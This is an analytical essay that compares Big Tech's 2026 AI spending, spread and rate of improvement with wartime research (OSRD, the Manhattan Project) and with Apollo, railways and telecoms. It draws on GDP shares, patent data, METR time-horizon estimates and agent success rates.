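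Fitzgerald counts more than $210 billion of spending in the third quarter, while the *Financial Times* counted $207 billion, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Fitzgerald's figure is higher because it includes equipment that Amazon has on long leases.

Oracle expects capital expenditure of $90 billion to $95 billion in its 2027 fiscal year, according to IBTimes Australia's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle*. SpaceX, which is also building data centres, plans $88 billion for 2026. Adding both to the four-company total would bring it to about $910 billion. The four-company figure is a better basis for comparison, however, because Oracle's fiscal year doesn't match the calendar year and SpaceX also builds rockets.

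Even that figure includes things that have little to do with AI. In the third quarter, Amazon's cloud division accounted for $51 billion of the company's $79 billion in spending. Most of the rest presumably went into warehouses and delivery. The four companies spent about $250 billion in 2024, and they would have kept building ordinary data centres even without chatbots.

Capital expenditure of $730 billion, the middle of the companies' range, is about 2.2 percent of US GDP. *Q3 2026, Advance Estimate* (2026), a summary from the Republican members of Congress's Joint Economic Committee, puts GDP at an annual rate of $33.0 trillion in the third quarter of 2026. The Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) later raised the estimate of that quarter's growth, but by too little to matter here.

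The spending is also heavy for the companies that pay for it. The four companies' combined free cash flow, the money left after running costs and capital expenditure, fell from $209 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62 billion in the year to September 2026. The Manhattan Project, by contrast, took 1% of federal spending.

Growth in both efforts has been limited less by money than by shortages of trained people in the 1940s and of working machines now. OSRD had an effectively unlimited budget, but its divisions fought with other agencies over scientists. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Microsoft recently cut its 2026 plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late with data-centre capacity, though its finance chief said that demand still exceeded supply.

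### One year of AI, measured in Manhattan Projects

The table puts the main figures together, along with those for Apollo, the American programme that landed people on the moon.

| | OSRD, 1940–46 | Manhattan Project, 1942–46 | Apollo, 1960–73 | Four AI spenders, 2026 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost in dollars of the day | $536 million | $2.2 billion | $19.4 billion | $720–740 billion |
| Cost in 2026 dollars, roughly | $10 billion | $34 billion | $150 billion | $730 billion |
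| Share of US GDP, highest year | under 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 2.2% |
| Main purchases | research and prototypes | uranium and plutonium plants | rockets and spacecraft | chips and data centres |
| Source for the cost | Gross and Sampat | Congressional Research Service | Congressional Research Service | Fitzgerald |

How many Manhattan Projects do the four companies pay for in a year? There are at least three defensible answers.

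If inflation is the only adjustment, the answer is about 21:

$730 billion ÷ $34 billion ≈ 21

This is Sunak's comparison from Delhi, and it ignores how much poorer America was in 1945.

If the measure is the burden on the economy in a single year, the answer is between five and six:

2.2% of GDP ÷ 0.4% of GDP ≈ 5.5

The Congressional Research Service rounds the project's share to one decimal place, so the true multiple could be anywhere from about 4.9 to 6.3.

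The third method takes the project's whole cost and divides it by one year's GDP, which was about $228 billion in 1945. That gives just under 1 percent, and the answer falls to a little over two:

2.2% of GDP ÷ 0.96% of GDP ≈ 2.3

So the same two efforts can differ by a factor of 21 or a factor of 2, depending on the method, without any error in the arithmetic. But the first and third methods don't compare the efforts fairly, because they set one year of AI against five years of the bomb project.

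Comparing totals is fairer. The four companies spent $1.1 trillion from the start of 2023 to June 2026, according to *四大科技巨头AI资本开支突破万亿美元 今年计划投入7450亿美元* (2026), an account of *Financial Times* figures by the Chinese financial site 金融界. If they keep to their plans, they will spend about $425 billion more in the second half of 2026. That would bring the total to roughly $1.5 trillion, which is 4.6 percent of one year's GDP, or nearly five times the Manhattan Project's share.

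Both fair comparisons, year with year and total with total, therefore give a multiple of about five. That is the best single number to quote, with the caveat that it compares data centres with uranium plants.

### Where the totals go wrong

By July 2026 the four companies had spent $1.1 trillion since 2023. That total included about $305 billion spent by the end of June, out of the $745 billion they planned to spend in 2026. People often add a yearly figure to a running total that already contains part of it, which here would give more than $1.8 trillion and count the $305 billion twice. *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* (Morales, 2026) reported both figures under a headline that called the $745 billion "additional", which leads to this error if taken literally.

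A less obvious error is to divide worldwide spending by American GDP. These companies build data centres in many countries, so 2.2 percent overstates the share of its GDP that the United States is spending. Dividing by world output, roughly $120 trillion, gives about 0.6 percent, which probably understates the American share because so much of the construction is in the United States. The right figure for the United States lies between the two, but the companies don't break down their spending by country in their investor guidance.

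The opposite mistake is to count all American military spending, which reached about 38 percent of GDP during the war, as spending on technology. This makes AI look one seventeenth the size of the wartime effort. Even the Manhattan Project, the costliest research programme of the war, took only about a hundredth of that military spending.

### Laboratories or munitions plants?

The most serious objection to all of these figures is that a data centre is more like a munitions plant than a laboratory. When it uses a finished model to answer millions of customers' questions, it is making a known product in bulk, much as a munitions plant does, and nobody would count shell factories as wartime research. On this view, most of the $730 billion should be excluded from the comparison.

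AI developers can reply that their experiments run on the same machines. To find out whether a new training method works, a researcher has to train a model with it, often many times and at several sizes. For that researcher, the data centre is an expensive laboratory instrument, like a particle accelerator.

I think the reply is correct for some of the hardware, but it doesn't rescue the whole total.

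The companies' results suggest that a large part of it serves paying customers. Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in the third quarter, and Meta told investors that its Muse model needs a lot of computing just to run.

However, computing power sold as a cloud service may be used for research by the customer. Oracle builds data centres for OpenAI, and Amazon rents computing power to AI developers. Published accounts are little help in separating research from other spending. Amazon, for example, reports research together with the cost of running its infrastructure.

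No reliable figure is available for research spending, but if 5 percent of the four companies' capital expenditure paid for experiments and training, that would be 0.11 percent of GDP, a larger share than OSRD spent in any year. The true percentage is almost certainly higher, so AI research probably takes up more of the economy than OSRD did.

To match the combined spending of OSRD and the Manhattan Project in their peak years, AI research would have to take up about 0.5 percent of GDP, or between a fifth and a quarter of the capital expenditure. Including the armed services' own laboratories would raise the amount needed. AI research spending may be that high, but the published figures aren't enough to tell.

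This objection also applies to the wartime total, because most of the Manhattan Project's budget went on plants. Someone who removes data centres from the AI total should also remove the uranium and plutonium plants from the wartime total, which leaves a figure much closer to OSRD's $536 million than to $2.7 billion.

### What a government AI project could buy

Berg and Ho (2025), writing for Epoch AI in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, calculated what the American government would spend on AI if it devoted the same share of GDP to it as it once did to the bomb or the moon. The Manhattan Project's peak share, 0.4 percent, would come to about $122 billion a year in 2025. For the space programme they used 0.8 percent, or $244 billion. That percentage is twice the one in the table because it covers all of NASA at the time of Apollo, not only the moon landings.

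They then worked out how large a model the bigger budget could train. They assumed three years of spending, 80 percent of it on hardware, and chips that improve by 30 percent a year for the same price. The machines would train one model for 100 days, at 40 percent of their theoretical speed. The result was about 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations, nearly 6,000 times what they estimate for GPT-4. A second method, based on Nvidia's sales, gave 3 × 10²⁹. They settled on an estimate of 2 × 10²⁹ by the end of 2027, about two years ahead of the existing trend.

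Berg and Ho worried less about electricity than about time. The project would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average, but developers already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027. Time was a greater concern because engineers have to run a series of smaller experiments before they risk a very large training run, and more money can shorten that series only so much.

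Private spending has since exceeded the amounts in the scenario. The four companies' capital expenditure in 2026 is three times the Apollo-scale budget and six times the Manhattan-scale one. This spending hasn't produced a training run of the size that Berg and Ho describe, because rival companies divide the hardware and use much of it to serve customers. Berg and Ho estimated that pooling the country's existing compute would alone give the largest project four or five times as much.

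Their figures also show that training runs have grown quickly. GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, and Grok 3, released by Elon Musk's company xAI in February 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁶. That is a 19-fold increase in just under two years, or more than fourfold a year. OSRD's budget grew about sixfold in its second year and between threefold and fourfold in its third, so the two grew at similar rates. But operations get cheaper every year, whereas physicists didn't get cheaper to hire between 1941 and 1943.

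If chips improve by only 30 percent a year, spending must roughly triple each year for compute to grow fourfold. The four companies' capital expenditure has been growing by about 70 percent a year. Longer training runs and more efficient arithmetic can make up some of the difference. Beyond that, either the largest runs must use a growing share of the hardware, or the growth in their compute must slow.

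### Apollo, telecoms and railways

Apollo is the closest public programme to the Manhattan Project as a share of the economy. It reached the same 0.4 percent of GDP, but took a larger share of federal spending, 2.2 percent, because the federal budget was smaller relative to the economy. It also lasted nearly three times as long. Its funding peaked at $3.0 billion in fiscal year 1966, and the first Moon landing came in July 1969. At their 2026 rate, the four companies spend the entire cost of Apollo in about two and a half months.

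Both programmes had a single customer and a definite end point, and their funding rose and fell quickly. AI has no such end point, and Google and Amazon have told investors to expect substantially more capital expenditure in 2027. Fitzgerald thinks a combined trillion dollars is likely unless something slows the industry down.

In this respect AI is more like the large private building booms of the past. American telecommunications companies spent a little over 1 percent of GDP on their networks at the height of the internet boom in 2000. British railway investment reached about 7 percent of national income in 1847, though statistics from that period are imprecise. At 2.2 percent of GDP, the AI build-out is about twice the size of the telecoms boom and a third the size of the railway boom, relative to the economy.

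Railways and telecoms networks are better comparisons for the data centres than any wartime programme, because investors paid for all three in the hope of selling a service. The three differ, however, in what the spending leaves behind. Many investors lost heavily when the railway and telecoms booms ended, but the tracks and fibre-optic cables remained in use for decades.

Chips don't last that long. In the third quarter, Google put about 65 percent of its technical infrastructure spending into servers and networking equipment, which it expects to use for six years. The rest went into data centres, which have useful lives of seven to 40 years. If the other three companies divide their spending the same way, about $475 billion of the 2026 total will go to equipment that needs replacing by around 2032, or nearly $80 billion for each year of use.

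## How many kinds of work each changed

Railways and telephone lines mattered far beyond the companies that built them because they changed how farmers, miners and shopkeepers worked. Only a general-purpose technology has that kind of reach, and the usual tests for one come from *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, 1992).

1. Most sectors of the economy use it.
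2. It keeps improving.
3. It prompts further inventions in those sectors.

A technology has to pass all three tests. Nearly every workplace has ballpoint pens, but they stopped improving long ago and led to few other inventions. The National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) gives as examples steam engines, the factory system, electricity, chemical engineering, semiconductors, digital technology and the internet. The list includes semiconductors and digital technology, which grew partly out of wartime research, but not nuclear power or antibiotics.

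### Many technologies against one

OSRD's work can't pass or fail these tests as a whole, because it was a group of separate inventions. OSRD funded both penicillin and radar, but they had little else in common, and improvements to radar didn't make penicillin work better. Frontier AI is one technology with many uses, so when a developer releases a better model, programmers, lawyers and chemists can all use it the same day.

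The wartime scientists therefore had to achieve their breadth one project at a time, which was expensive but meant that one project could fail without harming the others. Gross and Sampat mention that work on synthetic penicillin failed despite high hopes, while other researchers succeeded in growing the drug from mould. A fault in a general AI model, such as a tendency to state false things confidently, can affect every use at once.

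"Broader" can mean producing more distinct technologies, as the wartime effort did, or having more uses per technology, as AI does. A fair comparison has to list the kinds of work that each wartime technology changed, then compare the combined list with AI's.

That list is shorter than one might expect from the number of OSRD's programmes. Gross and Sampat traced 3,137 patented inventions to OSRD funding, and about 56 percent of them were in communications, computing and electrical equipment. The table lists some of the areas where OSRD's share of American patents was highest.

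| Technology area | OSRD-funded patents | Share of all US patents in the area, 1941–48 |
|---|---|---|
| Communications, including radar | 671 | 6.9% |
| Electrical devices | 308 | 2.5% |
| Nuclear technology and X-rays | 194 | 12.5% |
| Computer hardware and software | 65 | 4.1% |
| Drugs | 27 | 1.7% |
| Semiconductor devices | 15 | 5.4% |

Radar alone accounted for 6.6 percent of OSRD's patents, compared with only 0.2 percent of American patents in the years before the war. Patent counts probably understate the medical work, since doctors tend to publish their results instead of patenting them. But electronics would still be at the centre of OSRD's portfolio even after a generous correction.

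### What became of the wartime inventions

Electronics and computing pass all three tests easily. Banks, hospitals, airlines and factories depend on them. The number of transistors on a chip doubled roughly every two years for decades. The sectors that bought computers used them to invent things, from airline reservation systems to medical scanners.

The third test is harder to apply to OSRD's own devices. By 1970, American patenting in the fields that OSRD had funded most heavily had grown over 50 percent more than foreign patenting in those fields. Gross and Sampat found that the local growth wasn't explained by inventors who built directly on OSRD's patents, or by the firms and inventors that had worked for it. New firms started up and others moved in near the places where the wartime work had been done, and their inventors learned from one another. So the war seems to have influenced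 later electronics more through the places and people it brought together than through any particular device.

Radar falls somewhere in between. Shipping, aviation, weather forecasting and the police all use it, and it led to the microwave oven, but most businesses have never needed to detect distant objects.

Nuclear power did not become the next great general-purpose technology, as many had expected it to. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the American Atomic Energy Commission, predicted electricity "too cheap to meter". The economist Vernon Ruttan recounts the technology's development in *Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?* (2006). In 1950 the Navy chose a reactor cooled by ordinary water for its first nuclear submarine, and the first large civilian plant followed from that choice. American engineers were running seven prototype plants of various designs in 1962, but by the mid-1960s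 the experiments had ended and two water-cooled designs, from Westinghouse and General Electric, had become the standard. Electricity companies did little research of their own because they thought of a reactor as just another way to boil water. By the end of the 1970s, worries about safety, health and the environment had halted the expansion of nuclear power.

Ruttan still counts nuclear power as a general-purpose technology. In *Review article*, the economist Jurgen Brauer (2007) objects that it supplied only 20 percent of American electricity in 2004 and 8 percent of all the energy the country used. Brauer is right, but a more basic problem is that nuclear power didn't change what electricity was used for. France came to get about 70 percent of its electricity from reactors, yet French factories used that electricity as they would have used any other. Nuclear electricity did not become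 as cheap as Strauss hoped. If it had, industry might have found new uses for it.

Antibiotics fail in a different way. They transformed medicine, since surgeons can attempt far riskier operations when they can control infection, and farmers give them to livestock, but most sectors don't use them. Every sector employs people whom antibiotics kept alive, which is an enormous benefit, but a bricklayer who survives pneumonia still lays bricks the same way. Antibiotics also do badly on the second test, because bacteria evolve resistance. Ruttan points out that medicine and farming need a growing amount of research just to keep the protection they already have.

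The three tests measure how widely a technology changes work, not how much good it does. Antibiotics, for example, may have done more good than several general-purpose technologies combined.

### Did the war create them?

Ruttan argues that American defence spending was a major source of six general-purpose technologies: aircraft, nuclear power, computers, semiconductors, the internet and space technology. The armed forces paid for research and bought early products that were too expensive or unreliable for anyone else. Those orders gave manufacturers the practice they needed to make the products cheaper.

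His best evidence comes from electronics. The University of Pennsylvania team that built ENIAC for the Army went on to design EDVAC, which kept its program in memory alongside its data, as computers still do. Two of the team's leaders founded a computer company in 1946. The office-machine maker Remington Rand bought it but disappointed them by showing little interest in commercial computers. IBM entered the market only because of the Korean War, and its first machine was called the Defense Calculator. IBM later learned to manufacture transistorised computers partly through its work on SAGE, an Air Force system for detecting and intercepting enemy aircraft.

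Engineers at Bell Laboratories, which belonged to the telephone company AT&T, built the first transistor in December 1947. By 1953 the Army Signal Corps was paying for about half of the laboratory's transistor development. As late as 1960, defence buyers accounted for almost 80 percent of semiconductor sales.

Brauer's main complaint is that Ruttan never seriously asks what would have happened without military money. Ruttan describes how each technology developed with that money and concludes that it was necessary. He also leaves out general-purpose candidates with largely civilian origins, such as the shipping container. In computing, Brauer points to two machines that were working by 1941, one by John Atanasoff and Clifford Berry in Iowa and the other by Konrad Zuse in Berlin. He thinks the war may have come at the right time to sponsor work that was already under way. It may even have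 held computing back, because military secrecy kept results from civilian engineers and military needs favoured designs less suited to civilian use.

Neither of Brauer's examples is a clear case of civilian progress. Zuse had support from Germany's state aeronautical research institute. Atanasoff abandoned his machine in 1942 when he left for a naval laboratory, which fits Brauer's suspicion that the war diverted talent. But his machine could only solve one kind of equation. It seems very likely that somebody would have built a general electronic computer without the war. It is much less clear who would have bought the first few hundred, given that a large office-machine company already owned the technology and wasn't interested in selling it.

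Most of Ruttan's evidence, including the semiconductor orders, SAGE and the internet, also comes from the Cold War rather than the Second World War. American space technology owed a lot to German rocket engineers, who had worked for the other side during the war. Someone who accepts Ruttan's whole thesis could still give the research of 1940 to 1945 only a modest share of the credit.

Ruttan also doubted that private firms could produce new general-purpose technologies, because they can rarely wait ten or twenty years for a return. Frontier AI is not a clear counterexample, even though private companies are paying for it. The Defense Department had funded AI research since the early 1960s, as Ruttan notes, and companies spent very large sums only once they had something to sell, or nearly did.

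### What AI could do and what people use it for

It is easy to overstate AI's breadth by confusing the tasks it could help with and the tasks people actually give it.

The best-known estimate of what AI could do came from researchers at OpenAI and the University of Pennsylvania in 2023. For the tasks listed in the American government's catalogue of occupations, they judged whether a language model, with suitable software around it, could at least halve the time needed without making the result worse. By this measure, which economists call exposure, AI could affect at least a tenth of the tasks of about 80 percent of American workers, and at least half the tasks of about 19 percent. If the estimate is even roughly right, AI could pass the first test. But the raters worked from written descriptions, without anyone carrying out the tasks.

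Records of use show a narrower range of work. Anthropic sorts samples of conversations with its Claude models by task. iAfrica reported that in November 2025, ten tasks accounted for nearly a quarter of consumer use and almost a third of the requests that businesses sent through their own software. Much of this was writing and correcting computer code. By February 2026, the ten most common tasks made up 19 percent of consumer use, according to The Decoder, but programming still accounted for 35 percent. Computer and mathematical jobs make up less than 4 percent of American employment.

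Part of the fall from 24 to 19 percent reflects programmers who still used AI for code but had moved from the consumer website to Anthropic's separate coding tool, so the fall overstates how quickly use broadened. All these figures cover only Claude, which is especially popular with programmers. Data from ChatGPT would probably show less concentrated use.

In its March report, Anthropic (2026) suggests that use is concentrated because the first people to adopt a technology pick a few valuable uses, such as coding, while later adopters bring a much wider range of tasks. If so, the concentration would be temporary. The figures so far are consistent with this explanation, but three months of data can't establish it.

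How well the model does a task matters too. For its January report, Anthropic weighted each task by Claude's success rate and by the task's importance to the job, which changed the ranking of occupations. By this measure, Claude could do a large part of the work of data-entry clerks and database architects. In a survey that Anthropic (2026) launched in April, respondents reported that AI could do more of their work than the usage records for their occupation implied, and over 35 percent expected it to be able to do most of their work within a year. People who answer an AI company's survey are probably more enthusiastic about AI than most.

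*Where Is the AI Jobs Apocalypse?* (McCrory, 2026) reports that one in five American companies uses AI in at least one part of its business, rising to two in five in the information sector. McCrory, who is Anthropic's head of economics, adds that AI doesn't systematically handle all the tasks of any job. This is weak evidence against AI's breadth, because general-purpose technologies usually change jobs without taking them over. The low share of companies using AI is a better reason to say that it hasn't yet passed the first test.

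Statistics on AI use also count firms whose work has hardly changed, such as one whose staff occasionally ask a chatbot to tidy an email. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), which drew on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude, found that the most valuable uses often meant reorganising jobs and workplaces around it.

AI's effect on office work has probably been greatest at Anthropic. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the number of code changes per engineer rose about fivefold, contracts processed per legal employee about threefold, and deals per salesperson by 70 percent, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*. Hires per recruiter rose by 40 percent. The effect therefore reached several professions, but very unevenly. Some of the gains must also come from the company's extraordinary growth, since a salesperson closes more deals when more customers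 want to buy. More code is also not necessarily better code. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their AI agents produce.

The work that frontier AI has changed is done at a screen. A model can help a plumber write an invoice or diagnose a fault, but it can't replace a pipe. Wartime research changed different jobs, including those of ships' navigators, surgeons and radio engineers, many of whom worked with physical equipment or patients. The two sets of jobs overlap less than a count of sectors would suggest.

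### Inventions in other fields

Frontier AI clearly passes the second test, since models have improved quickly and the price of a given level of performance has fallen. The evidence on the third test is limited.

A sales representative at Anthropic used AI to build a customised sales dashboard in three or four hours. Non-technical employees there went from two coding sessions with AI agents a month in August 2025 to 90 in May 2026. People who could never write software now make tools for their own work. This is the kind of invention Bresnahan and Trajtenberg described, though a dashboard is a modest example.

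The larger examples come mostly from specialised AI. AlphaFold, from Google's DeepMind laboratory, predicts the shapes of proteins, and two of its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. In 2025 the European weather centre began running a forecasting model trained on past weather alongside its traditional physics-based model. Both systems have changed how scientists work, but neither is a frontier model, because each does only one job.

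Whether these successes should count for AI depends on what AI means. If it means the underlying method, in which a neural network learns from large amounts of data on specialised chips, they should, and the case that AI is a general-purpose technology is already quite strong. But AI then looks a bit more like the wartime portfolio, because people had to build the protein and weather systems separately. If AI means only the general models, it is one technology with many uses, but it has a much shorter record of prompting inventions elsewhere. It isn't fair to take the uses from one definition and the discoveries from the other.

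### A new revolution or more computing

The economist Carlota Perez would say that the question is badly posed, because she treats AI as a powerful new stage of an existing revolution rather than a separate one. She divides modern economic history into five technological revolutions, beginning with the mechanised cotton industry in the 1770s. The fifth is the revolution in computing and telecommunications, which she dates from Intel's first microprocessor in 1971. In her scheme, a revolution is a family of related technologies with a cheap new input at its centre, such as oil or microchips, and it brings new infrastructure and new ideas about how to run a business. She places AI in the fifth revolution because it runs on chips, learns from text that people put on the internet, and reaches its customers over existing networks.

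The opposite view is popular in Washington. *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), a White House paper by the Council of Economic Advisers, predicts that generative AI will start a new wave of economic transformation and compares it with the Industrial Revolution. The council works for a president who has promised to win the AI race, and its paper discusses investment and growth more than why this should count as a new wave.

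A better argument is that AI opens up kinds of work that fifty years of ordinary computing barely touched. A traditional programmer has to write down the rules for a task. Nobody can state the rules for summarising a legal dispute or recognising a sarcastic complaint, but a model can learn to do both from examples.

AI's dependence on chips also doesn't prove that Perez is right. Early power stations burned coal to drive steam engines, yet nobody concludes that electricity was a late stage of steam. Electricity counts as separate because factories and homes eventually reorganised around it. By that standard Perez has the better case today, because few firms outside the technology industry have reorganised around AI. Her case could become the weaker one within a few years if the changes inside companies like Anthropic spread.

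### If AI is itself a product of the war

If Perez is right about AI and Ruttan is right about computing, then AI is a late product of the wartime research effort. In that case AI could never be the larger jump, because everything it achieved would also count as an achievement of the wartime effort.

AI descends partly from wartime research. Radar receivers needed crystal detectors, and wartime work on purifying germanium and silicon for them helped Bell Laboratories to make the transistor. The first program that ENIAC ran was a simulation for the hydrogen bomb. But AI also draws on many other sources. The graphics chips that made modern neural networks practical were developed for video games, and much of the training text comes from online arguments, shopping and recipes. The wartime engineers also relied on earlier technology, including electricity and the radio industry's vacuum tubes.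 If a technology deserved the credit for everything later built on it, most of the credit for AI would go to the nineteenth century rather than the 1940s.

As with penicillin, it makes more sense to credit the war only with the time it saved. If the war brought electronic computing forward by five years, and that lead lasted, the world has the AI of 2026 five years sooner than it otherwise would have. But the lead could have shrunk if AI development later had to wait for cheap chips or for enough text on the internet.

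Nobody knows how long the delay would have been without military support. For the internet alone, Ruttan thought it might have been at least a decade, while Brauer doubts there would have been much delay.

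## How fast each moved from idea to wide use

How many years the war saved depends on which of three things is measured: the time from a scientific result to the first working device or drug, the rate at which it then gets better or cheaper, or its spread from first use to common use. Physicists and engineers took less than seven years to get from the discovery of nuclear fission to a bomb, yet eighty years later only nine governments have one. Penicillin stayed in the laboratory for more than a decade, then reached whole armies within about three years of its first use in a patient.

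### From laboratory to battlefield

The German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split uranium in December 1938, and the US Army tested a bomb on 16 July 1945. Roosevelt appointed a uranium committee in 1939, but the NDRC's leaders disagreed about whether fission had any military use. Even after a panel of physicists recommended a stronger effort, they spent only a few hundred thousand dollars on fission research. In October 1941, as Gross and Sampat recount, Bush told Roosevelt what the laboratory results implied and warned him that nobody knew whether full-scale uranium separation would work. Roosevelt told him to proceed. The test came 45 months after that meeting, so more than two fifths of the time between the discovery and the test had passed before the government made a serious effort.

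Radar went much faster. John Randall and Harry Boot first ran their magnetron in Birmingham in February 1940. The Radiation Laboratory began work that November with about 20 scientists and was testing sets on the roofs of MIT by January 1941. The Army asked it for experimental aircraft sets in February. The Royal Navy fitted a microwave set to a small warship in March, 13 months after the magnetron first worked. By 1943 the Radiation Laboratory had largely moved on from the core technology to engineering and production.

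The proximity fuze had no founding discovery, so its timeline has to start with the American project in August 1940. The hard part was building a radio that could survive being fired from a gun, which subjected it to about 20,000 times the force of gravity. When roughly half of a test batch worked in January 1942, the Navy ordered pilot production at once. A year later the cruiser *Helena* used the fuze to shoot down a Japanese aircraft. But Allied commanders didn't let gunners fire it over enemy-held ground until December 1944, because they feared the Germans would find a dud and copy it.

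| | Starting point | First working system | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | fission, December 1938 | test, July 1945 | 6 years 7 months |
| Microwave radar | magnetron, February 1940 | set on a warship, March 1941 | 1 year 1 month |
| Proximity fuze | American project, August 1940 | first aircraft shot down, January 1943 | 2 years 5 months |
| Penicillin | Fleming's discovery, September 1928 | first patient at Oxford, February 1941 | 12 years 5 months |
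| Chatbots | transformer, June 2017 | ChatGPT, November 2022 | 5 years 5 months |

AI was not unusually fast by this measure. Counting GPT-3 as the first working system would cut AI's interval to three years, which is still longer than radar or the fuze took.

Penicillin moved fastest in production. American firms made about 10 million units a month in 1941, 117.5 billion in June 1944 and more than five times that in June 1945. The cost of 100,000 units fell from $20 to under $1, which cut the price of treating one patient from about $200 to less than $10. Gross and Sampat also give 425 million units for December 1943, but this looks too low. The total usually given for that year is about 21 billion units, which averages about four times that much a month, and December's output was presumably above average.

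### What shortened the work

OSRD and the Army saved time by starting the later stages before the earlier ones were finished. In 1942 the scientists in charge of the uranium work proposed building pilot plants for all five ways of making bomb material before anyone had shown that any of them worked at scale. This would have been absurd in peacetime, since some of the plants were sure to be useless, but building them one after another could have added years.

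Penicillin shows a drawback of running rival methods in parallel. While some companies learned to grow the drug from mould, OSRD's medical committee organised a search for a synthetic version, which ultimately failed. Several leading firms were already working on synthesis, so the committee issued unfunded token contracts, mainly to make it easier to license patents and share information. Manufacturers worried that a synthetic drug would make their new fermentation plants worthless, and this reportedly slowed investment.

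The armed services also reduced the risk that nobody would buy the product, by buying radar sets in bulk and taking most of the early penicillin. But the companies that first worked on natural penicillin used their own money, and officials had to persuade several of them to take part. Later the government supplied materials, technical advice and some funding, and helped pay for new factories.

Few companies had the facilities or experience to make radar parts, so researchers could not just hand a prototype to a factory, as they had expected. Instead, manufacturers sent engineers to work at the Radiation Laboratory, and its researchers followed their designs onto the production line.

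AI companies use two of these methods. Several pursue similar models at the same time, and they order data centres for models that nobody has trained yet. But they have no assured buyer, so misjudging demand could be very expensive.

### How quickly the models improve

The best-known measure of AI's rate of improvement comes from METR, a research organisation in Berkeley. It pays skilled programmers to complete a set of computing tasks, times them, and gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which METR predicts that the model will succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method, which fits a curve that can be written as:

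chance of success = σ(b × (log h − log t))

Here *t* is the time a skilled person needs, *h* is the model's horizon, *b* is how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer, and σ is the same S-shaped curve that Epoch uses. When *t* equals *h*, the model's chance of success is one half. A two-hour horizon refers to the person's time, and the model usually finishes several times faster.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that the model behind the original ChatGPT had a time horizon of about 30 seconds. GPT-4 reached 4 minutes in March 2023, o1 reached 40 minutes in December 2024, and GPT-5 reached 3 hours in August 2025. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, reached 12 hours.

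People usually quote this trend as a doubling time, which is easy to misread. The conversion is:

growth per year = 2^(12 ÷ doubling time in months)

METR first estimated, in March 2025, a doubling every seven months, or about 3.3-fold growth a year. A doubling every four months, which is closer to recent estimates, would be eightfold growth a year. In January, METR (2026) put the doubling time for models since 2024 at 89 days, which would be about 17-fold. The difference of about four months between METR's two doubling times therefore means about a fivefold difference in a year's growth.

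The data are too uncertain to settle which of these is right. Lee quotes METR's David Rein, who wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Going from GPT-4's 4 minutes to Opus 4.6's 12 hours took about 7.5 doublings in 35 months, or one every 4.7 months. But METR's range for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 hours to 66. The uncertainty about that one model means annual growth could have been as low as 4.4-fold or as high as nearly 11-fold.

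On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a setting that stops a fitted curve from following a few data points too closely. The correction lowered recent horizons by up to a fifth. With horizons doubling every four months, that is less than six weeks of progress, so it matters much less than the noise.

A larger problem is that equal multiples of time may not be equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. A tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The tenfold gain from GPT-4 to o1 fell mostly within the easier range, while the later rise from 40 minutes to 12 hours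 was above it. This suggests that METR's chart overstates progress in 2023 and 2024 relative to 2025.

METR also ran out of hard tasks. When it added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that it couldn't reliably measure anything above 16 hours. Its tasks are unusually tidy, in that a program can check the answers, and nearly all involve software, machine learning or computer security. The people METR timed were new to each task, so they probably took longer than someone who did that job every day. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin adds that the sample of people was small and biased, and concludes that the chart shows almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace office workers. That goes too far, since models did get steadily better at the same tasks, but the hours on the chart aren't equivalent to hours of work in an actual job.

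On 20 November 2026, METR published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

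### The same models at real work

OpenAI has begun to publish how often its agents succeed at tasks its researchers give them. The success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 percent to 35 percent. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 percent at writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI cautions that its staff may have changed which tasks they hand over as the agents improved, so the real gain could be larger or smaller.

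These are big improvements in about half a year, but from a much lower level than METR's chart would suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, estimates the length of the tasks models can do with 80 percent reliability, a level at which someone might leave them to work unsupervised. It puts this at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, after adjusting upward for vague instructions and broken tools. Forecasts based on METR's trend were 33 to 41 times higher. Part of the gap is because METR timed outsiders, and by Naam's account an expert who already knows the work could be up to ten times quicker. Even a tenfold difference would leave a factor of three or four unexplained.

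Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

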